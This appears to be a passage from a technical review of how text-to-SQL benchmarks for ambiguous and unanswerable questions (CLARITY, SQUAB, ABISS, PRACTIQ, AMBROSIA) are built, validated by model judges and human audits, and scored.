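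A clearer case would be "How many people can sit in the stadium with the largest capacity for seated spectators?" The context there completely settles the meaning of "capacity". The horses question suggests that requiring a unanimous vote also discards usable items, since a single model can block an item with a doubtful argument.

### How many questions survive

The paper reports the share of original questions lost at each step. The table below gives the losses for column ambiguity as percentages of 7,000 Spider questions or 1,534 BIRD questions. The last two columns compare the number of questions that should remain after these losses with the number Sarwar and colleagues report.

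| Source and pivot terms | Unsuitable query | No similar columns | Term rejected | Question rejected | Screened out | Should remain | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, one lexical | 9.5 | 33.8 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 3.8 | 545 | 490 |
| Spider, two lexical | 40.1 | 32.0 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 0.03 | 240 | 39 |
| Spider, one semantic | 9.5 | 20.4 | 36.5 | 24.5 | 0.4 | 612 | 612 |
| Spider, two semantic | 40.1 | 26.1 | 25.6 | 7.4 | 0.01 | 57 | 57 |
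| BIRD, one lexical | 2.4 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 37.4 | 3.5 | 148 | 145 |
| BIRD, two lexical | 6.3 | 49.5 | 32.5 | 10.4 | 0.3 | 17 | 13 |
| BIRD, one semantic | 2.4 | 14.0 | 35.8 | 28.7 | 0.5 | 286 | 260 |
| BIRD, two semantic | 6.3 | 28.6 | 52.6 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 37 | 32 |

More than 90% of Spider questions fail to become ambiguous in any one of these ways. The schema causes many of these failures. A third of the questions are excluded from the single lexical group because no other column has a similar enough name. Because CLARITY leaves the database unchanged, it cannot use a question unless the schema already contains a competing column.

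A question with two pivot terms requires a query with two suitable columns, each with its own competitors and its own acceptable term. About 40% of the Spider queries don't have two suitable columns. Sarwar and colleagues attribute the shortage of multi-facet questions to the lack of queries with several columns and to their own strict checks, and the percentages support both.

The loss percentages don't match all the final counts, though. The losses for two lexical terms on Spider leave about 240 questions, six times the 39 that the paper reports. The mismatch is larger for ambiguous values. On Spider, the losses for a single value add up to 101%, yet the paper reports 297 questions. On BIRD, the losses leave about 31, and the paper reports 421. The percentages and counts may come from different runs. Either way, the percentages are only a rough guide to where questions fail.

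CLARITY has 2,425 ambiguous questions, of which 200 have two ambiguous terms. Those 200 are a small sample for supporting the benchmark's distinctive claim about multi-facet ambiguity, especially when split by dataset and type. Most of its multi-facet questions are unanswerable rather than ambiguous. The counts also have no category for questions that combine the two, such as the earlier one about the "capacity" of the "newer" stadiums, where one term is ambiguous and the other has no column.

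### Which part of Spider?

Sarwar and colleagues write, in the same words in their April 2026 preprint and the July conference paper, that they used the development and test splits of Spider and BIRD. That doesn't fit a total of 7,000 Spider questions, because Spider's development and test splits together have 3,181. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Spider* lists 7,000 questions for training and 1,034 for development, and *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026) gives 2,147 for the test split.

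The 7,000 is unlikely to be a misprint, because the percentages for semantic ambiguity give the reported 612 and 57 questions only if the total is 7,000. So CLARITY's Spider questions almost certainly come from the training split. The BIRD total of 1,534 is the size of BIRD's development set, according to *Learning from Imperfect Data* (2024).

A model trained on Spider has probably seen the original question and database with one gold query. Given the vaguer version of the question, it could reproduce that query and get credit for a valid reading without detecting the ambiguity. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using the BIRD questions, but only 45 of those have two ambiguous columns.

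### Starting from a table

Before SQUAB, Papicchio and colleagues built a simpler tool, DAMBER, described in their 2024 paper. An existing generator called QATCH first fills templates with column names to produce clear questions and queries about a table. DAMBER then replaces a column name in the question with a vague label. For a table of abalone, a kind of shellfish, the request to show every "Length" becomes a request to show every "distance". The gold queries return the length, the diameter or the height.

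Ten annotators supplied DAMBER's labels. They searched 13 tables for columns that could be confused, marked 252 of 1,321 column pairs as ambiguous, and suggested an average of 1.8 labels per pair. Human labels are not always natural either, since few people would ask for the "distance" of a shellfish. Relying on human labels also limits the tool to annotated tables.

SQUAB removes that limit and works on any single table. It creates a column ambiguity in three stages. The paper's example is a `Limits` table with columns for the airline, permitted baggage weight, permitted number of bags and date.

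The first stage looks for columns with similar names. An embedding model turns each name into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two names with vectors a and b, the similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. SQUAB groups the names using a threshold of 0.7. Here it puts `BagWeight` and `BagPieces` together.

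In the second stage, GPT-4o finds a broader term that covers the whole group, in this case "baggage limit". If the columns have nothing in common, the model returns an empty result and the attempt ends.

The third stage produces the queries before the question. A template supplies a query about one column:

`SELECT Airlines, MAX(BagWeight) FROM Limits GROUP BY Airlines`

A program makes the second query by replacing `BagWeight` with `BagPieces`.

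GPT-4o then receives both queries, the broader term, and the table, and writes one short question that fits both queries: "What is the maximum baggage limit for each airline?" The prompt instructs the model to use plain words instead of column names and to keep the ambiguity.

Weight and number of bags make a good pair because it makes no sense to add them together. A traveller might want both figures, however, and neither query returns both. Papicchio and colleagues have not been consistent about whether to include such readings, so the number of readings in a benchmark is partly the builder's choice. In the 2024 paper they rejected queries that return all the matching columns, because this does not work when a query calculates something such as a maximum. *Evaluating Ambiguous Questions in Text2SQL*, a short account of the same tool by Papicchio, Cagliero and Papotti, gives three gold queries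 for a question about the "size" of an abalone, which return its length, its diameter, and both together.

*nvBench 2.0* (2025) works in a similar order for charts. Its pipeline starts with one unambiguous chart, adds alternatives for choices such as the data column or chart type, and then has a language model write a request that fits all the resulting charts.

### Scope and attachment without new tables

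SQUAB can also produce the structural ambiguities for which Saparina and Lapata generated whole databases. It takes their query templates and looks for existing tables where the templates make sense.

For scope, a program searches for two columns with a many-to-many link. A table of gyms and classes would qualify if gyms offer several classes and classes run at several gyms. GPT-4o then decides which column is the entity (the gym) and which is the component (the class). The distributive query lists the pairs:

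`SELECT DISTINCT gym, class FROM gyms`

The collective query keeps only classes that every gym offers:

`SELECT class FROM gyms GROUP BY class HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT gym) = (SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT gym) FROM gyms)`

SQUAB discards a test if a query returns nothing, so at least one class must run everywhere. The paper's example uses basketball players and teams, with the question "List the Player every Team support." This test would pass the filter only if some player appeared in the table with every team. The question is also ungrammatical, which is surprising after a step meant to produce natural English.

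For attachment, the program looks for different values in one column that share a value in another. In a table of accommodation, some hotels and some pods both cost 200. The question "List hotels and pods priced at 200" then has two possible filters:

`WHERE Type = 'Hotels' OR Type = 'Pods' AND Price = '200'`

`WHERE (Type = 'Hotels' OR Type = 'Pods') AND Price = '200'`

SQL applies `AND` before `OR`, so the first filter returns hotels at any price and pods at 200, while the second applies the price to both. A simple rule also requires a column with a label such as "Name", so that "hotels and pods" can refer to the names in the answer.

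Even with a shared price, the two readings can return the same rows, as they do if every hotel in the table costs 200. Saparina and Lapata avoid this by adding a row that belongs in only one of the answers. Papicchio and colleagues define different readings as queries with different results, but the filtering step they describe only removes empty results.

Few ordinary tables have the structure needed for scope or attachment questions. SQUAB made 442 scope questions from AMBROSIA's databases, which Saparina and Lapata designed for the purpose. It made only 32 scope questions from 33 tables of Beaver, a company database, along with 34 attachment questions and 253 column questions. The low scope and attachment counts may partly reflect how rarely these ambiguities arise in company data. But SQUAB also misses many of them because of its single-table rule, since companies usually store many-to-many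 links in separate tables, as AMBROSIA does.

### Why not simply ask a model?

A language model can write an ambiguous question and its queries in one step, but Papicchio and colleagues avoid this for two reasons. They say direct requests lead to simpler and less varied questions, and they want to control which part of the query becomes ambiguous, such as the column inside `MAX`. Templates also provide the SQL without extra work.

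Papicchio and colleagues tested a direct alternative to SQUAB by giving GPT-4o a table, a definition of the ambiguity and three examples. On the Beaver tables, this method produced 164 valid ambiguous questions, compared with 319 from SQUAB. They attribute the lower count to invented details and queries that did not run. The direct method did better on attachment ambiguity, with 57 questions to SQUAB's 34, probably because it did not need a table that matched a fixed pattern.

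The evidence on variety is weaker. A plot of SQUAB's column questions shows that they cluster by source database rather than by query type, which the paper presents as a sign of variety. But the plot includes no questions from the direct method, so it cannot show that SQUAB's are more varied. Models scored lower on average on SQUAB's questions, which fits the claim that they are less simple, but badly formed questions would also lower the scores.

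Newer work relies more on models and adds rules about what they must record. A prompt in *Learning to Retrieve* (2026) gives a model an SQL query and asks for a clear question, an ambiguous one that hides two to six details, and a list that links each vague term to a fragment of the query. The terms must appear word for word in the question, and the fragments must be real parts of the query, so a program could check both. The types include ambiguity about time, sorting and table joins, which CLARITY leaves out. However, the list gives only the intended meaning of each term. A simulated user can answer from it, but it doesn't include the other readings a model should have found.

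Lin and colleagues give GPT-5.1 the schema, the original question and its gold query, and ask it to introduce exactly one specified flaw into the question. The model may return no change if no valid one exists. Gemini 2.5 Pro and then human reviewers check the results. PremiseSQL pairs each of its 1,800 flawed questions with the original, so researchers can see whether a model reacts to the flaw or merely objects to many questions.

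In *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*, Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues (2026) also rewrite BIRD questions to allow other readings, then filter them with test queries and a model's judgment. Each of the 664 remaining records pairs every ambiguity with its resolution. In their example, a request for "the top earners" has two such pairs, one for how many people to list and one for what counts as earnings.

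*FALCON* (2026) looks for ambiguity that arises by accident instead of injecting it. It generates a query and a question from a table, then uses a small model trained on AMBROSIA to score the question's ambiguity from 0 to 10. If a language model confirms the ambiguity, the system makes up to three attempts to write a query for another reading. This can catch ambiguities that a recipe for injecting them would never produce. But if all three attempts fail, the item stays in the dataset as an unambiguous pair, even though a model has confirmed that the question is ambiguous.

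### What each method can and cannot make

The table compares the two pipelines with the column replacement used in AmbiQT and PRACTIQ.

| | Column replacement | CLARITY | SQUAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Question, query and database | Question, query and database | One table |
| Left unchanged | Question | Database and intended query | Table |
| Artificial part | Column names | Wording of the question | Question and queries |
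| Record of the ambiguity | Old column and its two replacements | Pivot term, matching columns or values, and the intended one | Related columns, the link between them, and a query for each reading |
| Most ambiguities per question | One | Two | One |

CLARITY's record is the most useful for finding out why a model failed, because an evaluator can check whether the model noticed the right word and columns, as well as whether it noticed a problem. SQUAB's record is better for checking answers, because the queries for all the listed readings exist before the question is written. In CLARITY, only the intended query comes with the original data. A program can write the others by swapping column names if the columns are in one table, as in the claims example. If the columns are in different tables, the query also needs different joins, and the published algorithms include no step for this.

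CLARITY defines ambiguity as a term that fits several columns or values, so it cannot produce questions with ambiguous grammar or with words like "recent" that leave a threshold open. It also bans exact column names, which excludes the common case where a user's word matches one column but the user means another. SQUAB covers grammatical ambiguity, but not ambiguous values or questions that require several tables. Papicchio and colleagues chose single tables so that a model's difficulty with joins would not be mistaken for difficulty with ambiguity.

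SQUAB is easier to extend because it has a separate procedure for each type of ambiguity. To test this, one of its creators added questions like "How many cars did we sell in 2024?", which can mean individual vehicles (`COUNT(*)`) or different models (`COUNT(DISTINCT Model)`). This took about three hours and fewer than 100 lines of code, though a newcomer would presumably need longer.

Both pipelines also share a limit of column replacement: neither would list the sum of standing and seating as a reading of "capacity".

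Ghoroghchian and colleagues made 2,537 further records without changing the question or the database. They withheld the evidence notes that come with BIRD questions, which changes only K, the supplied knowledge, in the definition f(q, D, K). They kept questions for which the note improved the performance of at least one model. That shows the note was useful, but not that the question has several readings without it. If the note contained a fact that appears nowhere in the database, removing it could instead make the question unanswerable.

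## How do builders check that a generated question deserves its label?

A builder can record exactly what changed in a question and still be wrong about the effect, as with the question about "English Channel" battles that turned out to be unanswerable. Builders therefore check their questions by running the queries, having language models vote, and asking people to audit a sample.

Running the queries is the easiest check and the least open to dispute. For the stadium table, a program can confirm that `MAX(standing)` and `MAX(seating)` both run and return different numbers. The check doesn't show whether anybody would use "capacity" for either. It also depends on the current rows, so the program would discard two different readings that happen to return the same answer.

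Builders can have several models vote on whether a word in the question could refer to either of two columns, or whether a query that runs answers what the user asked. But the models can agree on a wrong judgment. Human audits usually come last and cover only a sample, so they estimate how many bad questions remain without removing them.

ABISS combines all three checks, and Sullutrone and colleagues report in unusual detail what each one removed.

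### How ABISS produces its candidates

Three open models write the questions: GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, Qwen3.5-122B from Alibaba and Nemotron-3-Super-120B from NVIDIA. They start from a database, not from an existing question. Each model writes one candidate for every combination of 11 databases, 13 question types, three styles (formal, colloquial and interrogative) and four levels of SQL difficulty. Together they write 5,148 candidates for the BIRD databases and the same number for the Spider databases. Seven of the question types are ambiguous, four are unanswerable and two are answerable.

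The model first receives the definition of the question type and the schema with some sample rows. It returns the question, any accompanying evidence, and "hidden knowledge" that the tested system will not see. For "List recent courses", the hidden knowledge could specify that one user means this term and another means the last five years. For an unanswerable question, the hidden knowledge describes what is missing. The same model then writes the gold query from a separate prompt, or one for each reading of an ambiguous question.

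Sullutrone and colleagues count the two readings of an ambiguous question as two items, which gives 7,920 items per dataset before any checks.

### The ten stages

Each stage examines only what survived the one before. The percentages show how many of the items entering a stage did not leave it.

| Stage | Test | Who decides | Removed, BIRD | Removed, Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question does not repeat an earlier one | Program | 2.1% | 2.6% |
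| 2 | The gold queries run, and the two readings give different results | Program | 27.9% | 33.2% |
| 3 | The question fits the definition of its type | Vote | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 4 | The gold query answers the question | Vote | 15.2% | 13.7% |
| 5 | An answerable question that comes with evidence needs it | Models write SQL, a program compares results | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 6 | Another model reaches the gold result if it has the hidden knowledge | Models write SQL, a program compares results | 25.4% | 19.6% |
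| 7 | No model can answer an "unanswerable" question | Models write SQL, then vote on it | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| 8 | The explanation of what is missing is correct and useful | Vote | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 9 | The question fits its own type better than any similar type | Vote | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| 10 | The question has the requested style | Vote | 2.0% | 1.6% |

After checking, 36.3% of the BIRD items (2,871 items, with 2,098 distinct questions) and 37.7% of the Spider items (2,984 items, with 2,203 distinct questions) remain. Generating and checking both datasets would cost about $350 at commercial providers' prices.

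Stage 2 removes the most candidates. A gold query must finish within 1.5 seconds and return at least one real value. The program also rejects queries whose answer could change for reasons unrelated to the question, such as those that use today's date or cut off a ranking in the middle of a tie. For an ambiguous question, each gold query must fail when the program scores it as an answer to the other reading. If one reading fails a stage, the other is removed too, which accounts for some of the losses.

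In stage 6, the other two models receive everything a system could learn by asking the user, and at least one must reach the gold result. If neither does, the hidden knowledge may be too vague or the gold query may be wrong, but the question may also just be hard, and the stage cannot distinguish these cases. This probably helps explain why about half of the candidates requested as simple survive the ten stages, compared with about a quarter of those requested as highly complex.

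Stage 5 withholds the evidence and removes a question if another model still reaches the gold result, which happened with nearly half of the questions it checked. Stage 7 removes an "unanswerable" question if the judges accept any query written for it, but passing this test doesn't prove that no query exists.

Model judges tend to favour whichever option comes first in the prompt. To correct for this, Stage 9 counts a vote for a competing type only if the judge repeats it with the order of the options reversed.

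### How much a vote is worth

From stage 3 onwards, a model's vote on a question it wrote does not count. That leaves two judges, and in most voting stages both must approve the question because a tie removes it.

Sullutrone and colleagues recorded the writers' votes but did not count them. Excluding those votes was justified, because in stage 4 GPT-OSS approved its own gold queries more often than its general leniency would explain, by 7.3 percentage points relative to Qwen3.5 and 4.9 relative to Nemotron. Counting all the writers' votes and attempts would have changed 1,587 of 33,938 decisions.

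The choice of judges also affects which items are removed. Stage 4 removed 921 items, and the two judges disagreed on 647 of them. Among the removed items it had not written, Qwen3.5 alone would have kept 76%, while GPT-OSS alone would have kept 11%.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, where the task was to decide whether one sentence supports or contradicts the other. Each pair already had labels from 100 people. If k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between the errors of any two, the number of independent votes is roughly

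n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at φ = 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss, with ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and found that using different model families did not eliminate the shared errors.

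Neither experiment involved SQL, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so the correlation may be lower for database questions. If it were the same, the two judges whose votes count in ABISS would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

Stage 6 is less prone to this problem because two models are less likely to produce the same wrong table by chance than the same wrong "yes". But all the models see BIRD's column descriptions, including the inaccurate ones, so a misleading description could still lead the writer and both judges to the same mistake.

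### What people found in the samples

The audits of ABISS, CLARITY and PRACTIQ differ in size, but even more in what they asked people to judge.

| Benchmark | Sample | Judgement | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABISS | 130 questions | The category is right | 90.8% |
| ABISS | 160 gold queries for those questions | The SQL is right | 83.1% |
| ABISS | 70 ambiguous questions among them | Both readings are natural | 84.3% |
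| CLARITY | 448 items | The item fits its assigned definition | 93.7% to 100% in nine of ten groups, 81.2% for ambiguous values on BIRD |
| PRACTIQ | 160 questions | The question fits its assigned category, yes or no | 93.75% |
| PRACTIQ | 180 questions | The annotator chooses the assigned label from nine | 88.33% |

Both PRACTIQ figures come from the same kind of question, 20 per category. In the yes-or-no task, annotators saw the proposed category and only had to accept or reject it. In the other task, they had to choose it over eight alternatives, some very similar. They sometimes chose "missing output column" for a question whose filter column was missing. Dong and colleagues also showed them only some of the values in each database, so an annotator who did not see a value could not tell whether the database lacked it or the display had left it out.

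Leaving the 20 answerable questions out of the yes-or-no average does not explain the difference, because annotators accepted all 20 and including them would raise the average to 94.4%. Many of the 21 errors in the nine-way task probably reflect overlapping categories and missing information more than bad questions. The errors also suggest a practical ceiling of about 88% on that task, since that is roughly how well the experts did.

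Dong and colleagues also had two experts rate each of 90 conversations from 1 (perfect) to 5. The averages were 1.15 for factual accuracy, 1.41 for helpfulness and 1.57 for naturalness.

CLARITY has the best percentages, but they come from an easier test. Three experts judged by majority vote whether each item met the definition of its label. Even the question about addresses in the state "U.S. states" could pass, because the term fits several values. The audit did not separately measure whether the questions sounded natural.

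The sample of 448 may also be smaller than it looks. The total is consistent with eight questions for each kind of problem in each dataset, with four versions of the conversation for every ambiguous question. Sarwar and colleagues say the 93.7% for semantic ambiguity on Spider reflects one error, which matches 15 out of 16. On that basis, the 81.2% for ambiguous values on BIRD would mean 13 questions out of 16.

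The ABISS audit was more demanding, which may partly explain its lower figures. Two doctoral-level experts examined five questions of each type from each dataset. The combined figures hide large differences between the datasets. The experts accepted 92.5% of the gold queries on Spider but only 73.8% on BIRD, where misleading column descriptions and longer schemas may both have caused mistakes. For natural readings, the rate was higher on BIRD (91.4%) than on Spider (77.1%), but each group had only 35 questions, so the difference is five questions.

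If the 160 SQL judgements were independent, the true share of correct gold queries is probably between 77% and 89%. The experts saw the assigned category and worked together, so we cannot tell from the audit whether they would have disagreed as often as the two people who worked separately to label KaggleDBQA.

None of the three audits reports whether the listed readings were complete. An auditor could accept standing and seating capacity as two natural readings without noticing that a third, total capacity, was missing.

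### When the same models write, judge and take the test

Sarwar and colleagues ran the finished CLARITY benchmark on GPT-5, which wrote its questions, on the three models that judged them, and on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the construction. The writer might score higher if the questions are phrased the way it would phrase them, and a judge might score higher if it helped to reject questions that it would later have misread.

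In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found such an advantage in machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts, translated all three models' texts and scored the translations. On average, each model's own benchmark ranked that model first. When an independent metric scored the translations, Claude ranked only 0.09 places higher among the three on its own texts than on the other models' benchmarks. When Claude also did the scoring, the advantage grew to 0.55 places.

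The effect may be weaker for database questions in English. Xu and colleagues worked mainly with languages such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models wrote repetitively. They say that model-specific patterns are minimal in languages the models know well. *Silencer* (2025), which also measured how generated benchmarks favour the models that wrote them, attributes the bias to several causes.

The most direct evidence for text-to-SQL comes from ABISS. Sullutrone and colleagues built a second BIRD dataset in which Qwen3.5 wrote every question, cast every validation vote and played the user who answers a system's clarifying questions. They then compared the three council models on 988 questions from each dataset. When the systems knew the category of each question, their SQL accuracy changed as follows:

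| Model | Change from the council's dataset to Qwen3.5's |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | +6.8 points |
| GPT-OSS | −1.6 points |
| Nemotron | −4.3 points |

Qwen3.5 therefore gained 8.4 points relative to GPT-OSS and 11.2 relative to Nemotron, and both 95% intervals lie above zero. Three other comparisons, using predicted categories or the quality of explanations, showed differences in the same direction but were inconclusive. The advantage remained in a further run that kept Qwen3.5's questions but had the council play the user, so it came from the questions.

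Some of the gain may still be luck. Qwen3.5's starting score on the answerable questions in the council's dataset was unusually low, at 73.7%. Two runs with identical prompts on 145 of those questions scored 73.8% and 80.7%.

The council considerably reduced the advantage that models have on their own questions. On the main datasets, its members scored on average only 0.2 points better on their own questions than expected from the questions' difficulty, with an interval from −0.8 to 1.1. Stage 6 slightly favours council members, because a model tends to solve again what it solved during validation. When the questions that only one council model had let in were removed, that model's lead over outside models changed by at most one point.

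Comparing a model's own questions with those of its fellow council members cannot detect an advantage that all three share. But two models from outside the council, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash, were the best at recognising whether a question was answerable, ambiguous or unanswerable, so any shared advantage was too small to put a council member first.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 20% of its gold queries are wrong, a slightly higher error rate than in the ABISS sample. System A's true accuracy is 75% and system B's is 72%. On the 800 questions with correct gold queries, A gets 600 right and B gets 576.

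If neither system ever reproduces a wrong gold result, they score 60.0% and 57.6%. Both scores are far too low, but A still leads by 2.4 points, only slightly less than the original 3. Sullutrone and colleagues reason similarly that errors in the gold queries affect comparisons less than absolute scores, because every system answers the same questions.

Suppose B tends to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the gold queries, and reproduces 40 of the 200 wrong results while A reproduces 10. A then scores 61.0% and B scores 61.6%, so the weaker system ranks higher. Comparisons are reliable only if the errors affect both systems about equally, which is least likely when one system resembles the model that wrote the gold queries.

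Unnatural readings can also favour systems that always ask for clarification. ABISS runs each ambiguous question twice, with a simulated user who has a different reading in mind each time. If 16 of 100 such questions have one natural reading and one far-fetched one, as the audit suggests, a system that always asks and writes perfect SQL succeeds in all 200 conversations. A second system also writes perfect SQL, but asks only when both readings are natural and otherwise answers the natural one. It fails the 16 conversations in which the user has the far-fetched reading in mind, so it scores 92%, even though many real users would prefer it.

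Label errors have affected leaderboard rankings. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that SQL experts found errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev, a small version of BIRD, and 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer and harder relative of Spider. Re-evaluating 16 systems from the BIRD leaderboard changed their scores by −7% to 31% in relative terms and moved some systems by as many as nine places.

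People made those datasets, so human authorship doesn't guarantee correctness either, and synthetic benchmarks built from them can contain the same errors. CLARITY may avoid some of these errors because it writes a new question from each SQL query. PRACTIQ keeps most of Spider's questions and derives its gold queries from Spider's, so a mismatch between an original question and its query can remain through every later change to the database.

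## How is an answer scored when several queries are right, or none is?

Benchmarks score ordinary questions by execution accuracy. A program runs the predicted query and the gold query, and the model gets credit if the results match. This comparison requires a single gold result, but an ambiguous question such as "What is the maximum capacity?" has several, and an unanswerable question about ticket prices has none.

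Some benchmarks specify what the user has in mind, so that only one query counts as correct. If the user means seating, `MAX(seating)` returns 45,000 and scores 1, while the queries for standing room and the total score 0. This is fair only if the model could have learned what the user meant. A model that has to guess among m equally likely readings has an expected score of only 1/m, however good its SQL is. Sarwar and colleagues therefore use execution accuracy for whole conversations, in which the user has had a chance to clarify.

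### Scoring a list of queries

The alternative is to ask for every query that fits the question. Let G be the set of gold results and P the set of results from the model's queries. Then

recall = |G ∩ P| / |G|

precision = |G ∩ P| / |P|

Saparina and Lapata report precision and recall, and treat recall on ambiguous questions as the main score. They also report AllFound, the share of ambiguous questions for which recall is 100%. AmbiQT measures whether a model's top five outputs include either gold query and whether they include both. CLARITY has a lenient match, which requires at least one correct query, and a strict match, which requires exactly the gold queries.

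The table applies these scores to four possible outputs for the stadium question. The gold queries are the two that Dong and colleagues list, one for standing and one for seating.

| Model's queries | Recall | Precision | At least one found (lenient match, either in top five) | All found (AllFound, both in top five) | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seating | 50% | 100% | yes | no | no |
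| Standing, seating | 100% | 100% | yes | yes | yes |
| Standing, seating, total | 100% | 67% | yes | yes | no |
| Total | 0% | 0% | no | no | no |

The third model found every reasonable reading but fails the strict match because the gold list omits the total. If the list included it, the third model would pass and the second would fail. An incomplete list therefore distorts strict match more than it distorts the other scores.

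AllFound and the top-five scores have the opposite weakness, because they don't penalize extra queries. Saparina and Lapata leave out precision when they take a model's top five outputs, since no question has more than three gold queries. Even a perfect model would have 40% precision on a question with two readings and 20% on a clear one.

In *Probing Ambiguity*, the ranking of two systems depends on whether extra results are penalized. The paper compares its own system, AIR, with IntentRL, a model trained on AMBROSIA that writes five queries for every question. With the full database in view, IntentRL found all the gold results for 82.3% of 440 questions, against 75.8% for AIR. But it also returned more distinct results than the gold list contained on 76.4% of the questions, compared with 33.0% for AIR. Under a "perfect match" rule, which allows no extra results, AIR scores 49.1% and IntentRL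 20.2%. A user who has to choose from the list would probably prefer AIR, while a program that picks the best candidate automatically might do better with IntentRL.

Strict and lenient match in CLARITY also differ from the AMBROSIA scores in that they check the structure of the SQL. Sarwar and colleagues use them on Spider and report only execution accuracy on BIRD. A structural comparison can reject `SELECT seating FROM stadium ORDER BY seating DESC LIMIT 1`, even though that query returns the same value, 45,000, as `MAX(seating)`.

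None of these formulas works for an unanswerable question, because G is empty and recall would be 0/0. CLARITY adds a separate rule that the only valid output is "null".

### Why strict match falls as readings multiply

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of finding each reading, its successes are independent, and it never adds a wrong query. With m readings, it has a 0.8^m chance of a strict match and a 1 − 0.2^m chance of a lenient match.

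| Readings | Expected recall | Lenient match | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 96% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| 6 | 80% | 99.99% | 26% |

The model is equally skilled in every row, but it would seem to handle complex ambiguity badly if judged only by the strict scores and very well if judged only by the lenient ones.

In practice, a model's successes on different readings are not independent, because a model that gets a join wrong may fail on every reading at once. Strict match would stay at 80% for any number of readings if all the failures coincided, but would fall to 20% with four readings if none did.

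In CLARITY, a question with two ambiguous terms has at least four readings. The strict score can be lower on those questions even if combining two ambiguities adds no difficulty. If a model scores 64% on questions with two readings, and it gets each reading right independently of the others, it should score about 41% on questions with four. Only a score clearly below that would suggest an added difficulty.

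Listing every query is also harder than asking the user. If two terms each fit three columns, there are nine possible queries, but two questions with three options each would be enough to identify the intended one. A model can therefore detect both ambiguities, produce sensible questions about them and still score poorly on strict match.

### When different queries return the same result

Execution matching can give credit to a wrong query. The seating and total readings of "Which stadium has the largest capacity?" both return South on today's data, so a query for the total gets full credit even if the user means seating. The query `SELECT name FROM stadium ORDER BY name DESC LIMIT 1` also gets full credit, although it ignores capacity and returns South because S comes after N. With two stadiums in the table, a random name is right half the time. Accidental matches like these are more likely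 in AMBROSIA's tables of three to five rows than in a large company's tables.

A second database, in which North has 10,000 more standing places, would tell the two readings apart.

*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) automates this test. A language model reads the question and the schema, but not the gold query, and selects the relevant tables and columns. It then fills them with rows intended to expose mistakes. A critic, also a language model, scores the rows on qualities such as variety and valid links between tables, and can send them back for revision up to three times. The paper's metric, compound execution accuracy, counts a predicted query as correct only if it matches the gold query on both the original database and the new one.

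Across ten systems on Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0, accuracy fell by about 3 to 14 percentage points. GPT 5.4 had the largest drop, from 40.0% to 25.9% on Spider 2.0. On the original Spider data, the system C3 scored slightly higher than another system, Graphix (77.8% to 77.5%), but Graphix led 74.4% to 72.1% when one set of generated databases was added.

Some of the fall is inevitable, since a second test can only remove credit. The generated databases also vary in quality. The gold query returned nothing on about 7% of the best databases for Spider and 18% for BIRD, where any wrong query that also returns nothing passes.

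A stricter test isn't necessarily more accurate, either. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, compared Spider's own databases with a test suite, a set of several databases per schema on which two queries must agree. They altered gold queries and kept the alterations that changed a result somewhere in the suite. About 7% of these changed no result on Spider's own databases. But two SQL experts, who judged two models' answers without knowing the test results, considered only about 37% of the answers that failed the suite to be wrong. They also rejected 15% to 18% of the answers that passed.

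An AI-assisted audit by Liu and colleagues attributed many of the unjustified failures to suspected errors in the gold queries, unrealistic test data and underspecified questions. The stadium case is an example of an underspecified question. If a model takes "capacity" to mean the total, it passes on today's data but fails once North expands, even though its reading was reasonable. Testing on more databases makes it easier to tell readings apart, but it cannot show which one the user wanted.

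Execution matching can also reject good answers. One AMBROSIA question asks for lobbies or terraces that can accommodate 500 people, and the gold query returns only those with a size of exactly 500. *Probing Ambiguity* reports that AIR used "at least 500" and got no credit. On a question about salary ranges, AIR also lost credit because it added a column showing which job each range belonged to.

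### Naming the problem and its cause

In the simplest tests that require no SQL, a model classifies each question as answerable, ambiguous or unanswerable, and its score is the share of correct labels. That score depends on the mix of questions. In the BIRD part of ABISS, 53.8% of the items are ambiguous, 36.7% unanswerable and 9.4% answerable. A model that labelled everything ambiguous would score 53.8%. A model that labelled every ambiguous and unanswerable question correctly, but never labelled a question answerable, would score about 90%. Averaging the accuracy of the three classes would give these models 33% and 67% instead, which makes both failures much easier to see.

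The number of labels also affects the score. Random guessing scores 33% with three labels but about 8% with the 13 subcategories in ABISS. Sullutrone and colleagues therefore separate recognition of the broad type from the choice of subcategory, since a model may fail at one and do well at the other.

A model can still label a question correctly without identifying the problem. For example, it might flag the stadium question as ambiguous but produce the clarifying question "Do you mean the largest single stadium or all the stadiums together?", which misses the ambiguity between standing and seating. Sarwar and colleagues therefore score detection and identification separately. Detection accuracy is the share of ambiguous questions that a system flags. For match accuracy, a language model judges whether the system's clarifying question and suggested columns agree with CLARITY's record of the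 ambiguous term and the columns it could refer to.

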